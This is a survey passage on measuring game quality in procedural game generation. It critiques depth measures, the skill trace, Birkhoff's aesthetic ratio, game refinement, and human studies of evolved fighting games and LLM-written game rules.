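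Khalifa, Green and colleagues, in *General Video Game Rule Generation*, multiplied the two gaps instead:

S = (O_smart − O_baseline) × (O_baseline − O_random).

O is a player's overall result, with 90 per cent of the weight on wins and 10 per cent on points. The baseline player was ordinary MCTS, and the smart one was a variant that had won the framework's 2014 competition. The product is largest when the two gaps are equal. But the formula as written also rewards some games in which the random player beats the baseline and the baseline beats the smart player, because both gaps are then negative and their product is positive.

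Khalifa and colleagues multiplied S by the share of rules that took effect during play and by a factor that penalized short games. They also required that objects rarely leave the screen, a common fault in earlier evolved games. The easiest way to meet this requirement was a rule that undoes every movement, and some of the resulting games stayed frozen until time ran out. All players get the same result in a frozen game, so its score is 0. Presumably the search returned these games because it had found none with a positive score. For Aliens, a version of Space Invaders, people preferred games built from simple templates to the evolved ones in all 14 comparisons in which they chose a winner.

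### Depth as a ladder of strategies

Two gaps cover only three levels of skill. *Depth in Strategic Games* (Lantz, Isaksen and colleagues, 2017) defines depth over the whole range of skill, as a game's capacity to allow "a ranked sequence of approximate solutions", which it calls a strategy ladder. A strategy here is a complete program for playing the game, including when to search ahead, how to evaluate positions and which rules of thumb to follow.

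They picture the ladder as a graph, with the computing resources a strategy uses (such as operations, working memory or program length) on the horizontal axis and how well it plays on the vertical axis. In a deep game, small increases in resources keep bringing better strategies, all the way from beginner to perfect play.

Some games lack depth because one trick solves them. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. A player can win every winnable game by writing the pile sizes in binary and always leaving an even number of ones in each column. With large piles, players who don't know the trick gain little from thinking slightly harder, so the graph is nearly flat until players learn the trick, when it jumps to the top.

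Other games lack depth because only exhaustive search helps. An example is a game whose inventor lists every possible sequence of moves and tosses a coin to decide who wins each one. Players can't learn any rules of thumb, because the result of one sequence provides no information about the others. Lantz and colleagues say that games of pure search don't feel deep or support lifelong learning. Deep games are partly ordered, so rules of thumb can replace much, but not all, of the search.

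Koster (2018), in *Depth and Design*, objects that not all strategies form a ranked sequence. In rock-paper-scissors, each choice beats one rival and loses to another, and fighting games have much richer versions of this structure. Learning can also require a player to abandon an approach that used to work, which the ladder does not represent. Koster adds that researchers have no good way to measure how much computation a rule of thumb takes. He quotes the designer Dan Cook's warning that a definition of depth without a psychological filter will always include games that interest machines but bore people.

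Koster's test case is Set, in which players race to spot three cards that are all alike or all different in each of several attributes, such as colour and shape. Twelve cards contain only 220 possible groups of three, so a program can check them all immediately and has almost nothing to learn. People find some kinds of match much easier to see than others. They improve by choosing and combining about equally strong ways of looking at the cards, and can disrupt their opponents by taking cards that would complete easier matches. A ladder of search programs would therefore have almost no levels, although people clearly differ in skill.

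Stephenson, Perez-Liebana and colleagues go further in *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth*, saying that nobody can call one game deeper than another without specifying which human or program is playing. They suggest testing many programs on a standard set of games, applying several measures of depth, and checking where the measures agree.

### Browne's skill trace

Historians often know only some of the rules of an ancient game, which can leave millions of ways to complete them. Historical evidence narrows these to hundreds, and Browne (2022) wanted to find the ones that people would have enjoyed and passed on. Rating players from large numbers of games would have taken hours or days per candidate, and Browne needed a measure that took seconds. *Quickly Detecting Skill Trace in Games* proposed the skill trace, an indication of a game's potential for tactical or strategic interest.

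The method compares an MCTS player with a copy that searches twice as much. Let b be the number of legal moves in a typical position.

1. A player with m × b playouts per move plays a match against one with 2m × b. At first m is 1.
2. The program doubles m and repeats, so the stronger player in one match becomes the weaker player in the next.
3. A match lasts 100 games, or fewer if the result reaches 95 per cent confidence sooner. The whole process normally stops after 20 seconds.
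4. The program plots the stronger player's results against m, with equal spacing for each doubling. It fits a straight line and extends it to the next doubling.

Browne leaves the match at m = 1 out of the fit. With only b playouts, the weaker player has tried each move about once and in effect chooses at random. The next b playouts go mostly to moves that have already won, so the stronger player is unusually good for its amount of search.

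When extra search helps, the player that searched less must have misjudged the position. People handle misleading positions by learning strategies, so Browne reads the plot as a sign that strategies could exist. The plot doesn't show what those strategies are, or distinguish strategies people could learn from the pure search that Lantz and colleagues exclude.

The fitted line alone underrates simple games. In tic-tac-toe, both players soon play perfectly and extra search stops helping, so the line heads towards an even result, as it would in a game of dice. Browne therefore combines the prediction with the earlier results:

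SP = y + (1 − y)|A|.

The formula is easiest to follow on a scale where 0 means the players are evenly matched and 1 means the stronger one always wins. On that scale, y is best read as the line's predicted height at the next doubling, and |A| as the fraction of the plot's area that lies under the results.

If the stronger player's advantage in five successive matches is 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, the line falls below 0 at the next doubling, so y is set to 0. The average advantage is 0.2, so SP is also 0.2. A game of dice would have an SP of 0. If the advantage stays at 0.5 in all five matches, SP is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75.

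As a check, Browne tried Last Chance Saloon, a game in which players fill a board with pieces and then roll a die to decide the winner. The trace was correctly flat at zero on both a small and a large board.

Browne then ranked 30 games by SP and compared the values with their BoardGameGeek ratings. Go came first and Dots and Boxes second, while tic-tac-toe and Mu Torere came last. Browne reports some correlation with the ratings and concludes that SP can distinguish between games with no strategy, some strategy and signs of deeper strategy. The finer ordering is less convincing. Reversi, which has a world championship under the name Othello, placed below the dice game Can't Stop, and chess placed below Gomoku. The ratings are also an imperfect test, because people don't rate games only for their depth.

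Browne lists one drawback, that the result depends on search time. In 20 seconds, m can pass 100,000 in tic-tac-toe but reaches only about 32 in Amazons, a game with far more legal moves. The program therefore compares near-perfect players in one game with beginners in the other. Large games also needed much longer runs: one hour for Go on a 9×9 board, four hours for chess and twelve for full-size Go, where m still reached only 4. Without m = 1, at most two results remain for full-size Go, and a straight line fits any two points exactly. The measurement therefore adds very little evidence for Go's first place, although that ranking is plausible.

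In a Ludii forum thread started by Piette (2022), *Game AI Applications for Historical Games Research, 11-14 April 2022, Maastricht*, Browne told a user that a rising line is a good sign and that a flat one can be too, if it stays well above zero. The only really bad sign is a flat line near zero. Browne also thought the method worked for chess, even though other kinds of search usually play it better than MCTS, because the method depends more on the players' relative strength than on how well they play.

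### Nine games of chess and a three-sided coin

Counting the rungs of a skill ladder requires choosing how often one player must beat another to be placed on a higher rung. An online essay, *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, uses a 60 per cent win rate as an example and describes two chess variants that change the number of rungs but leave the chess itself the same.

One variant is a match of several games. The essay uses ten, but nine avoids ties. Ignoring draws, a player who wins 60 per cent of single games wins at least five out of nine with probability

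Σ C(9, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 9,

which is 0.73. Luck matters less over nine games, so smaller differences in skill now count as a rung. A player who wins 54 per cent of single games wins 60 per cent of matches.

The other variant, coin-chess, begins with the toss of a three-sided coin. One side gives the win to the first player, another gives it to the second, and on the third they play chess. A player who wins a share p of chess games wins 1/3 + p/3 of coin-chess games, so a 60 per cent win rate falls to 53 per cent. To win 60 per cent of coin-chess games and gain a rung, a player must win 80 per cent of the chess games.

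In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games. If the best player is 2,000 points above the worst, the best player should win about 99.999% of the games between them.

| Game | Wins at chess needed for a rung | Rating points per rung | Rungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 60% | 70 | 28 |
| Best of nine | 54% | 29 | 70 |
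| Coin-chess | 80% | 241 | 8 |

The players need the same knowledge in all three. Browne's formula has the same weakness. If doubling the search raises the win rate at chess to 60 per cent at every level, the advantage is 0.2 and SP is 0.36. SP would be 0.72 in best-of-nine matches and 0.13 in coin-chess. A program that evolves games to raise SP could double a game's score by adding a rule that the first player to win five times wins the match.

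### Effort and knowledge as units of depth

One comment on the essay suggests dividing the range of ratings by playing time. This would stop designers from adding depth by repetition, but plain division would overcorrect, because nine games take nine times as long and produce only two and a half times as many rungs. The correction would have to match the rate at which repetition averages out luck. The essay's author had already considered the comment's suggestion and thinks it does not fix coin-chess.

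The essay proposes measuring skill in units of effort instead. Each player plays long matches, sometimes trying hard and sometimes half-heartedly. The difference between a player's best and laziest play is one unit, and the depth of the game is the number of these units between the worst player and the best. Chess, repeated chess and coin-chess all have the same depth by this measure, because long matches average out luck.

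This fix fails for contests in which effort makes no difference. One commenter gives the example of a game that the taller person wins. Players can't make themselves taller by trying harder, so the unit is tiny and the game appears enormously deep. The author agrees and doubts that any measure based on distinguishable levels of skill can avoid this problem.

For programs, effort can be measured in doublings of search. A designer could count how many doublings still give the stronger player a reliable advantage, however small, instead of adding up the sizes of the advantages as Browne does. Chance then increases the number of games needed but doesn't change the count. Detecting a win rate of 60 per cent at two standard errors takes about 100 games, and detecting the 53 per cent of coin-chess takes about 900. Using programs of this kind also rules out physical advantages such as height. But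 a game of pure search would still score well, because doubling the search could keep helping until the program had examined everything.

*Measuring strategic depth in games using hierarchical knowledge bases* (2017) measures what a player has to know. A program extracts rules from records of play and arranges them in a hierarchy, with general rules at the top and more specific exceptions below. In an arcade game, for example, "go right" might hold except when an enemy is in the way. The game counts as deeper if good play takes more rules and more specific ones. Repeating a game of chess or tossing a coin before it adds almost nothing to this knowledge, so neither counterexample changes the measured depth much.

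The study compared the measure with the depth players reported in a survey and found that the measure captured the differences very accurately. But the survey covered only three arcade games, which can be ranked in only six ways, so a measure unrelated to depth would match the players' ranking by chance one time in six.

Disorder can also inflate the size of the knowledge base. In the game whose inventor tossed a coin to decide the result of every sequence of moves, no general rule holds, so a perfect player needs a separate rule for almost every position. By this measure, it could be the deepest game of all. But its rulebook would be just as enormous because it has to list all the results, so the game would score much lower if depth were judged relative to the complexity of the rules, as Browne has suggested.

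## Elegance and other single formulas for quality

Judging depth relative to the complexity of the rules puts two qualities into one number. The Harvard mathematician George David Birkhoff proposed a ratio of this kind for works of art in 1933:

M = O/C,

where O is the order in an object, C is its complexity and M is its aesthetic measure. Birkhoff thought of C as the effort of attention that an object demands, and of M as the reward for that effort.

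### Order divided by complexity

According to Monoskop's *George David Birkhoff*, a polygon's complexity is its number of edges, and its order depends on such things as symmetry and whether it would stand up. A square has four edges. Birkhoff gives it 1 point for mirror symmetry, 1 for stability, 2 for looking the same after every quarter turn and 2 for having only horizontal and vertical sides, so M is 6/4, or 1.5. An oblong looks the same only after a half turn, so it gets one point fewer and its M is 1.25. Oblongs with different proportions, such as a postcard and a door, get the same value.

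The square came out as the most pleasing polygon. Futility Closet's *Graceful Figures* (2011) reports that a Ming jar ranked highest of eight vases, with 0.80, and that the opening of Coleridge's "Kubla Khan" received 0.83. The jar's and the poem's scores can't be compared because, as *Birkhoff’s aesthetic measure* points out, the definitions of O and C depend on the type of object. Most of the judgement therefore goes into the definitions. The reviewer in *Birkhoff on Aesthetic Measure* (1934) doubted that analysing "factors abstractly separated" could do much to explain a poem, in which form and content are fused.

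A ratio is a risky target for a search because shrinking the denominator is often easier than raising the numerator. Suppose one game has 100 units of rules and 28 levels of skill, and a trivial game has 5 units and 2 levels. The trivial game scores higher, at 0.40 to 0.28. The numerator can also be easy to inflate. Adding one sentence to the rules of chess to make it a best-of-nine match raises its count of levels from 28 to 70.

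*Simplest Interesting Game* measures the complexity of real games by writing each one as a short program and compressing the file. Checkers takes 646 bytes, Go 593, Dots and Boxes 499 and Hex 377, so Go would need to be about 1.6 times as deep as Hex to have the same depth per byte. But the figure for Hex leaves out the swap rule, without which the first player can always win. A search rewarded for depth per byte could score higher by deleting the swap rule, even though that rule makes the game fair.

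### Simplicity, clarity and efficiency

*Elegance in Game Design* (Browne, 2012) related a game's elegance to its simplicity, clarity and efficiency. Browne also discussed shibui, an idea from Japanese aesthetics that adds depth as a fourth quality. A shibui object looks plain at first and becomes more interesting the more time someone spends with it.

Spline, by Néstor Romeral Andrés, illustrates the idea. Two players take turns placing balls of their own colour on a 4×4 board. Four balls in a square can support another on top, so a full board forms a pyramid. A player wins by completing a line that spans any level. Most people need to hear the rules only once, and someone always wins before the last ball is placed. A variant called Spline+ lets balls drop when the balls beneath them are removed, which makes the game deeper but harder to explain.

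Simplicity is the easiest part of elegance to measure. *Ludii* (2019) estimates it by counting the tokens (words and symbols) in a game's formal description. The same paper uses clarity to mean how self-explanatory the description is to non-specialists. *An Empirical Evaluation of Two General Game Systems* (2019) acknowledges that this is subjective. Efficiency, in the everyday sense that no part of the game is wasted, can be observed only in play.

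Browne estimated both elegance and shibui from analyses of games' complexity. In his preliminary results, the shibui estimates were more reliable. That makes sense for a game like tic-tac-toe, which is simple and clear, has no unnecessary parts, and differs from a great game mainly in depth. Browne also described the two scores as largely independent of existing measurements of quality. They describe games, and there is no particular reason to expect that a search that raised elegance alone would find better ones.

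Even the token count depends on how the notation was designed. *An Empirical Evaluation of Two General Game Systems* compares Ludii with RBG, a language that describes games by regular expressions, which are patterns built from individual symbols. Ludii needs on average a third as many tokens for the same games, but the ratio varies from game to game, so the choice of language can affect a ranking. Ludii has ready-made words for common ideas such as sliding a piece or keeping a hand of cards, while an RBG author has to spell out a queen's movement in detail. A rule that Ludii's designers did not foresee takes many words instead of one. A score for brevity therefore favours familiar mechanisms, which is a drawback for a program meant to invent new ones.

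### A target length and a job for every piece

Jakub Kowalski and Marek Szykuła put both simplicity and efficiency into the score for their generator of chess-like games, which they describe in *Procedural Content Generation for GDL Descriptions of Simplified Boardgames*. A program that searches ahead plays each candidate against itself and against a random player, and the score is

P/15 × (L_M + L_D + 2W + 3S + 2C + 6 − 3|B_M| − |B_R| − 2R).

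The terms have these meanings:

- P is 0 if any playout fails to finish in time, and 1 otherwise.
- L_M rewards games that aren't too short, and L_D rewards games in which the searching program takes longer to beat itself than to beat the random player.
- W is highest when the number of legal moves is close to a chosen value.
- S is the share of games that the searching program wins against the random player.
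- B_M and B_R measure any advantage to one side, in the two kinds of match.
- C measures how close the rules are to a target length, and R measures how unevenly the players use the pieces.

A perfect game scores 1. The length term is a bell curve. If x is the size of the rules and s is the target,

C = exp(−(x − s)² / (2(s/4)²)).

Rules of exactly the target size get 1, rules 25 per cent longer get 0.61, and rules 50 per cent longer get 0.14. Rules half the target size also get 0.14, so a search can't raise the score by making the game trivial, as it could with Birkhoff's ratio. But somebody has to choose the target size in advance. Kowalski and Szykuła based theirs on the pieces of chess, so a chess-like game with rules as short as those of Hex would score lower.

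For R, which they call reducibility, let k be the number of kinds of piece and u_i the share of all the searching program's moves that it makes with kind i. Then

R = Σ(1/k − u_i)².

If the program uses five kinds of piece equally, R is 0. If it uses only one of the five, R is 0.8. If one kind never moves and the other four are used equally, R is 0.2² + 4 × 0.05², or 0.05, which lowers the game's score by less than 0.007. The term barely penalizes the flaw it was meant to detect, because squaring makes small shares count for little. It also measures how often a piece moves rather than how much it matters, and a chess king may stand still for most of a game that is entirely about its safety.

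Kowalski and Szykuła found that C and R were the hardest terms to improve. On a 6×6 board they could evolve a whole population with scores above 0.98, but with larger boards and smaller populations the search usually got stuck at about 0.85 to 0.88. They present one 6×6 game that scored 0.99. Each of its five kinds of piece made between 12 and 28 per cent of the moves, and the two sides were perfectly balanced, with each winning 20 per cent of the games and the other 60 per cent drawn. One piece slides along a row or column if all the pieces in its way belong to the opponent, and can also capture its own side's pieces on some neighbouring squares. This rule is short when written as a regular expression, but a person would struggle to remember it.

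Later researchers tried to measure that struggle directly. Their program describes each piece in English by analogy with chess pieces and adds up a penalty for each part of the description. A queen has a penalty of 6, while a piece that steps one square diagonally and then continues outwards like a rook has a penalty of 78. In one set of games evolved for their strategic properties, the rules could still become absurd. Two games with almost the same strategic score, 0.978 and 0.971, had total penalties of 78,557 and 236.

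### Dice that nobody rolls

GAVEL's score has no term for brevity or unused parts, so it doesn't penalize a game for including dice that are never rolled. Todd and colleagues report that unused rules are a common failure. One mutation can add dice to the equipment list, but a second mutation is needed to add a rule for rolling them.

Dice that are never rolled could even help a game stay in GAVEL's archive, because GAVEL sorts games into cells by the features in their descriptions. The dice might put the game in an empty cell, where it would count as a new kind of game.

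Detecting unused parts is difficult because Ludii doesn't report which rules took effect during a playout. Khalifa and colleagues' score for arcade games used that information, but Todd and colleagues would hesitate to penalize unused parts even if they had it. A game with unused dice may be one mutation away from a game that uses them, and a penalty could remove it before that mutation occurs. Ludi's history supports this concern, since Yavalath descended from seriously flawed games that the program had kept.

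They suggest using the information to direct the search instead. If a program detected that the dice were idle, it could aim its next mutations at the rules of play, where the missing instruction belongs. Kowalski and Szykuła's generator already did something like this in 2015, with a mutation that writes new rules for the piece that players use least. A designer could also leave idle parts alone during the search and delete them from the finished games.

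Deleting rules needs some care, however, because a rule can matter without ever taking effect. A chess player who runs out of time loses. Careful players may never trigger this rule in a hundred games, so a counter would list it as unused, but it affects how long they think about every move.

### Game refinement

A much shorter formula comes from the computer scientist Hiroyuki Iida, whose game refinement theory reduces a game's appeal to two averages. Kananat and Iida (2017), in *First Results from Using Game Refinement Measure and Learning Coefficient in Scrabble*, derive it from the way a result becomes certain. Let G be the total progress made in a game and T its length. They assume that the information about the result at time t is

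x(t) = G(t/T)ⁿ,

where n depends on the observer. With n above 1, most of the information arrives late, as it does in a close match. The acceleration of x at the end of the game is n(n − 1)G/T². Kananat and Iida admit that nobody knows the physics of information in the brain, but think it likely that this acceleration obeys physical laws and that more of it feels more exciting. They drop the factor n(n − 1) and take the square root:

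GR = √G / T.

If n is 2 for one game and 3 for another, leaving out this factor changes their relative values by a factor of 1.7. That is a large change, because the "appropriate zone" for a good game runs only from 0.07 to 0.08.

The meaning of G and T varies, as it did for Birkhoff's O and C. In soccer, G is the number of goals (2.64 on average) and T the number of shots (22), which puts the sport inside the zone. In board games such as chess, G becomes the average number of legal moves and T the number of moves in a game. Published averages are 35 options and 80 moves for chess, and 250 options and 208 moves for Go, so

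GR(chess) = √35 / 80 = 0.074 and GR(Go) = √250 / 208 = 0.076.

Two of the world's most admired games thus fall close together in a narrow zone, but a game of pure luck can fall there too. In one such game, 35 cards numbered from 1 to 35 lie face down. On each turn a player turns up any card, adds its number to their total and puts it back, and a machine reshuffles the cards. After 40 turns each, the higher total wins. Players have 35 options per turn and make 80 moves in total, the same figures as for chess.

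Players don't even need the appearance of a choice. For example, a token could start midway between two players and move one step towards one of them on each of 13 coin tosses. Whoever has it on their side at the end wins.

| Game | Options per turn | Moves | GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 35 | 80 | 0.074 |
| Go | 250 | 208 | 0.076 |
| Drawing cards | 35 | 80 | 0.074 |
| Tossing a coin | 1 | 13 | 0.077 |
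| Tic-tac-toe, played until the board is full | 5 | 9 | 0.248 |

A search program could bring nearly any game into the zone by adjusting when the game ends. With nine options per turn, a limit of 40 moves gives a value of 0.075, whatever the options do.

Kananat and Iida say GR concerns emotional excitement and mental engagement, and allows comparisons between board games and sports. They don't offer it as a measure of depth, so the two games of luck are not clear counterexamples, because a contest of coin tosses can be exciting while it stays close. But they also say that GR reflects the balance between chance and skill, and that a higher value means chance is the stronger factor. The table contradicts this. Chess and the card game have the same value, although chess is all skill and the card game is all chance, and tic-tac-toe, which involves no chance, has by far the highest value of the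 five.

They measure difficulty with a separate formula, the game's length multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of options. The formula gives 284 for chess and 1,148 for Go. It also gives 284 for drawing cards, so adding it would not distinguish that game of luck from chess.

The theory's defenders use GR mainly to adjust games that already work. For Scrabble, Kananat and Iida defined G as the number of times the advantage swings from one player to the other, and simulated matches between programs with vocabularies of different sizes. GR ranged from 0.075 to 0.093 on the standard 15×15 board, partly above the zone, and from 0.077 to 0.081 on a 13×13 board. They concluded that the smaller board gives the best entertainment. A designer could reasonably try it, and starting from Scrabble rules out games like the coin toss, but they didn't ask any players which board they preferred.

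The evidence for the zone is thin. Kananat and Iida list values for six established games and sports. Five fall inside the zone, and badminton, at 0.086, falls outside it. To show that the zone identifies good games, someone would also have to calculate values for many bad ones.

### Three collections of pictures

Evolutionary artists often score hundreds of their own images, so researchers can use their work to test directly whether one formula works for everything. In 2022, two researchers calculated ten measures of visual complexity for three collections of greyscale images made by generative programs, and checked which measure agreed best with an existing score for each collection.

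| Collection | Existing score | Best of the ten measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,774 images of forms grown by a program of the artist Andy Lomas | Lomas's own ratings, 0 to 10 | Compression measure | 0.87 |
| 2,500 images of forms for 3D printing | Complexity calculated from each form's geometry | Structural complexity | 0.77 |
| 53 line drawings | Ratings by their creator, one of the researchers | Number of contours | 0.57 |

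The compression measure combines how much an image shrinks as a JPEG with how much error the compression introduces. The structural complexity measure filters out fine detail before measuring what remains, which suits images made of hundreds of thin stacked lines. A different measure did best in each of the three comparisons, and the compression measures that closely matched Lomas's taste did relatively poorly on the line drawings. Only two of the comparisons concern taste, because the printed forms were scored on their geometry.

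The researchers also knew how the line drawings had been made and that the artist preferred those with contrasting dense and empty areas. They therefore tried an eleventh measure, the asymmetry in the distribution of brightness, which correlated slightly better, at 0.58. A program searching for new kinds of image wouldn't have that knowledge to guide its choice of measure. Earlier experiments had also shown that each measure, when used as the score, pushes the images towards a particular style.

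The researchers then showed pairs of images to 201 members of the public, who made 5,341 choices about which image was more complex or which they liked more. People did not reliably prefer the images they found complex, and for the line drawings the artist's ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 with public preference. The evidence on Lomas's images is weaker. If each collection and question came up equally often, his images appeared in an average of only about one preference comparison each, while each line drawing appeared in more than 30. The researchers kept only the images with the more certain rankings, but one or two choices are little evidence of how much people like an image. The rankings of the line drawings are much firmer, and for those drawings even a formula that reproduced the artist's taste perfectly would have been a poor guide to what other people liked.

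## What happened when people played the high-scoring games

Researchers who generate games usually show that their search raised the score, but few ask people whether the high-scoring games are better to play. Browne had players rank Ludi's finished games, and several later studies have compared a score with the opinions of people who had no part in designing the score.

### Evolved fighting games

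In *Searching for Balanced 2D Brawler Games*, Shields, Mawhorter and colleagues (2022) evolved fighting games in the style of Nintendo's Super Smash Bros. They wanted games that are fair even though the characters differ. Each player controls one character and tries to knock the other off the screen. Every hit adds to a character's damage, and the more damage it has, the farther the next hit throws it. The generated games had two characters with one attack each, on a stage of up to ten platforms. The search could vary two dozen numbers per character, such as weight, jump force and attack direction.

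To score a game, a simple program played both characters. It kept moving towards a spot from which its attack would reach the opponent, with some random movement mixed in, and tried to get back whenever it left the stage. The score had six terms:

- a penalty for matches shorter or longer than 45 seconds, with a further 35 points off if nobody had won after a minute
- one point for every ten units of damage
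- one point for every hit
- a penalty if the characters took more than about 100 units of damage per life
- a penalty for any difference in the damage that the two characters dealt
- a penalty of one point for each life by which the winner finished ahead.

The last term has very little effect on the score. If one character wins without losing any of its three lives, the game's score drops by three points, which three extra hits would offset. Both fairness terms measure how close a match was, not how often each character wins.

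Shields and colleagues ran the search three times and, after each run, randomly picked one of the games that scored above 100. For comparison, they took three games that scored close to the average of about −10 in a batch of 100 that the program had generated at random. Twelve pairs of people played all six games in random order. The researchers then recomputed the scores from the human matches, leaving out the terms for match length and damage per life because people played more slowly than the program and sometimes stopped to joke or experiment.

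| Game | Origin | Score when the program played | Score when people played |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Evolved | 109 | 88 |
| C | Evolved | 129 | 146 |
| E | Evolved | 122 | 65 |
| B | Random | −12 | 12 |
| D | Random | −10 | 21 |
| F | Random | −10 | 13 |

The two columns are not on quite the same scale, but the evolved games were still well ahead of the random ones. On average, each evolved game lasted more than twice as long as the random games, and people landed more hits. Damage was also split more evenly between the players. The less damaged player's share was 19 percentage points higher than in the random games (50 per cent would be an even split).

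However, wins were no more even. The study could have detected only severe unfairness, since each pair played each game once, and a perfectly fair game splits 12 matches 9–3 or worse about one time in seven. But there is also no particular reason to expect a search that rewards close exchanges of blows to produce equal chances of winning. One character can land half the hits and still lose nearly every match if its hits throw the opponent less far.

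After each game, the players rated it for balance, enjoyment, design, immersion and how easy it was to learn, understand and control. As a group, the evolved games did reliably better only on ease of control. Still, 63 per cent of the players chose an evolved game as their favourite, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had picked at random. With about two dozen votes, chance would produce a share that high about one time in seven, so the preference is weak evidence that the search improved the games.

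The individual games differed more than the two groups did. Players found game C the most balanced and the easiest to control. They rated F, a random game, about as balanced as C but very hard to control, and three players called it "slippery". Its characters jump high and move fast, and one or two hits often kill. F got a low score because it produces few hits, though a match with few hits can still be fair.

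### Attacks that threw opponents backwards

In game C, both characters attack downwards, so a player has to jump over the opponent to land a hit. When the program played, the characters hopped over each other in a corridor and traded blows until one of them flew out. Most participants ended up playing nearly the same way as the program, because the stage and the attacks left them little else to do.

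Game E shows the opposite. Its attacks throw the victim diagonally backwards, towards the attacker, a feature that Shields and colleagues saw in many high-scoring games. This helps the score, presumably because the victim stays within reach instead of having to come back before the next exchange. Most people found it confusing. They lined up what looked like a finishing blow and went off the stage themselves. The program's matches could not reveal this problem, which comes from people's expectations about where a hit should send someone. When people played the game, its score fell from 122 to 65.

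Shields and colleagues noticed more generally that the evolved games became unpredictable and unbalanced when people played differently from the program. A single program explores only one way of playing. Its results carry over to people when the rules push everyone to play that way, as in game C, but can fail badly when the rules allow other ways. One remedy would be to have several programs with different playing styles play each game, and to distrust a high score that only one of them produces. This would catch games that depend on one program's style. It would miss the problem with backward throws, which confuse people but would not hinder any of the programs.

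### Mortar's credit for each rule

*MORTAR* (Nasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses players of different strengths to judge single rules as well as whole games. In its system, Mortar, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes rules for simple video games as short pieces of Python code, such as a rule that lets the player summon allies. Nobody can tell whether a rule is good without seeing it in a game, so Mortar builds games around each new rule by adding others one at a time, using a tree search to choose which combinations to extend. Every combination becomes a complete game with a level and a way to win.

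Five players try each game: three versions of MCTS, with 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 iterations, one player that moves at random and one that does nothing. Mortar ranks them by how often they win and compares this with the expected order. Five players form ten pairs. If C pairs finish in the expected order and D pairs in the reverse order, the game's score is Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

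τ = (C − D) / 10.

A perfect match gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. Because τ doesn't depend on the size of the gaps, a designer can't raise it by finding a weak player that loses by a huge margin, as happened in the space battle with expensive missiles. Deciding some games by a coin toss doesn't lower τ, as long as the players play enough games for the order to emerge. But with too few games, luck can produce a high τ. A game of pure chance ranks the five players at random, which gives a τ of at least 0.6 about 12 per cent of the time.

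Some departures from the expected order are not flaws. In AllyCraft, one of Mortar's games, the random player sometimes ranked below the player that did nothing, because careless moves can lose points. This reduced τ to 0.8, although punishing careless moves doesn't make a game worse.

Nasir and colleagues divide the credit for τ among a game's rules by adapting the Shapley value, a game theory method for sharing a group's winnings according to what each member adds. Suppose a game with only the new rule, A, has a τ of 0.2, and adding rule B raises it to 0.6. If A comes first, A adds 0.2 and B adds 0.4. The calculation also covers the case where B comes first, which requires the τ of a game with B alone. Mortar never builds that game, because every game in the tree contains A, so it counts that τ as 0 and credits A with the whole 0.6. Averaging the two orders gives A 0.4 and B 0.2.

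That could be badly wrong. If B alone would have made a game with a τ of 0.6, the full calculation would give A only 0.1 and B 0.5. Mortar averages a rule's credit over many combinations, which helps when the other rules vary, but it can still credit a new rule for what good rules alongside it contributed. The full calculation would require a game for every subset of the rules, and the number of subsets doubles with each rule added. Only about 17 per cent of the games that Mortar assembled worked.

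### Ten players and a "neither" option

Nasir and colleagues then had ten people play six of the games, grouped in three pairs. For each pair, the participants said which game was more interesting, more novel, more fun, easier to understand and more frustrating. They could also answer "both" or "neither". The total in the table is the number of votes for the four good qualities minus the number for frustrating.

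| Pair | Game | τ | More fun | More frustrating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TreasureHunt | 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | HuntBreakout | 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 22 |
| 2 | AllyCraft | 0.8 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| 2 | CrystalCavernsCommander | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | MagneticProwess | 0.6 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | HeroHunt | 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 16 |

Nasir and colleagues see a general correlation between τ and people's preferences. People preferred the game with the higher τ in the first two pairs and the game with the lower τ in the third, but tossing a coin for each pair would predict their preferences at least as well half the time. People's preference was strongest in the first pair, where the two values of τ are almost the same. HuntBreakout lets the player break through walls, which made a great difference to the participants but hardly changed the ranking of the simulated players.

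The votes also give reason to doubt the total. In the first two pairs, the game more people found fun was also the one more people found frustrating. A hard game can be both, so subtracting frustration may penalize the challenge that a score for skill is supposed to reward.

The option to answer "neither" lets people reject both games in a pair, which a forced choice would not allow. For each pair, only one participant in ten said that neither game was fun. Nasir and colleagues also totaled the "neither" votes across the questions, and found 7 for the second pair but only 1 and 2 for the others. They took this as a sign that the second pair's games were less meaningful, probably because they were too complex. But four of the seven votes came from the question about ease of understanding, so they show that people found the games confusing rather than pointless.

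Even with this option, a vote for the more fun of two games does not mean the voter had much fun. Participants also complained about the plain graphics and the lack of animation, which τ does not measure. Asking people to rate each game on its own, or checking whether they kept playing after the study, would better show whether the games were worth making.

### A simulated player that makes mistakes

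Shields and colleagues contrast their results with a more successful 2015 study by Aaron Isaksen, Dan Gopstein and Andy Nealen. These researchers searched for variants of one-button games of a chosen difficulty, using a simulated player with human limits on precision, reaction time and actions per second. In Flappy Bird, their best-known example, the player taps to keep a bird in the air and steer it through gaps between pipes, and one collision ends the game.

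A simple calculation shows why the mistakes matter. Suppose a player's taps miss the ideal moment by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, and a pipe forgives errors of up to 60 milliseconds. The player then crashes at about 4.6 per cent of the pipes. If q is the chance of crashing at each pipe, the average number of pipes passed is

(1 − q) / q,

or about 21. If a narrower gap forgives only 45 milliseconds, q rises to 13.4 per cent and the average falls to 6.5. A program with perfect timing would play both versions forever and find no difference between them.

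Shields and colleagues report that people's judgements of difficulty broadly agreed with the estimates from the simulated player. Flappy Bird makes this easier because everyone who plays it is trying to do the same thing, and players differ mainly in accuracy, which a few numbers can describe. The simulated novice that Collins and colleagues built for row-making games also reproduced human limits instead of playing as well as possible. Using an error model of this kind would probably have ruled out the evolved arcade games that required superhuman reactions. But such a model would not make a program choose the same strategies as people, and Shields and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of human play is feasible for more complex games.

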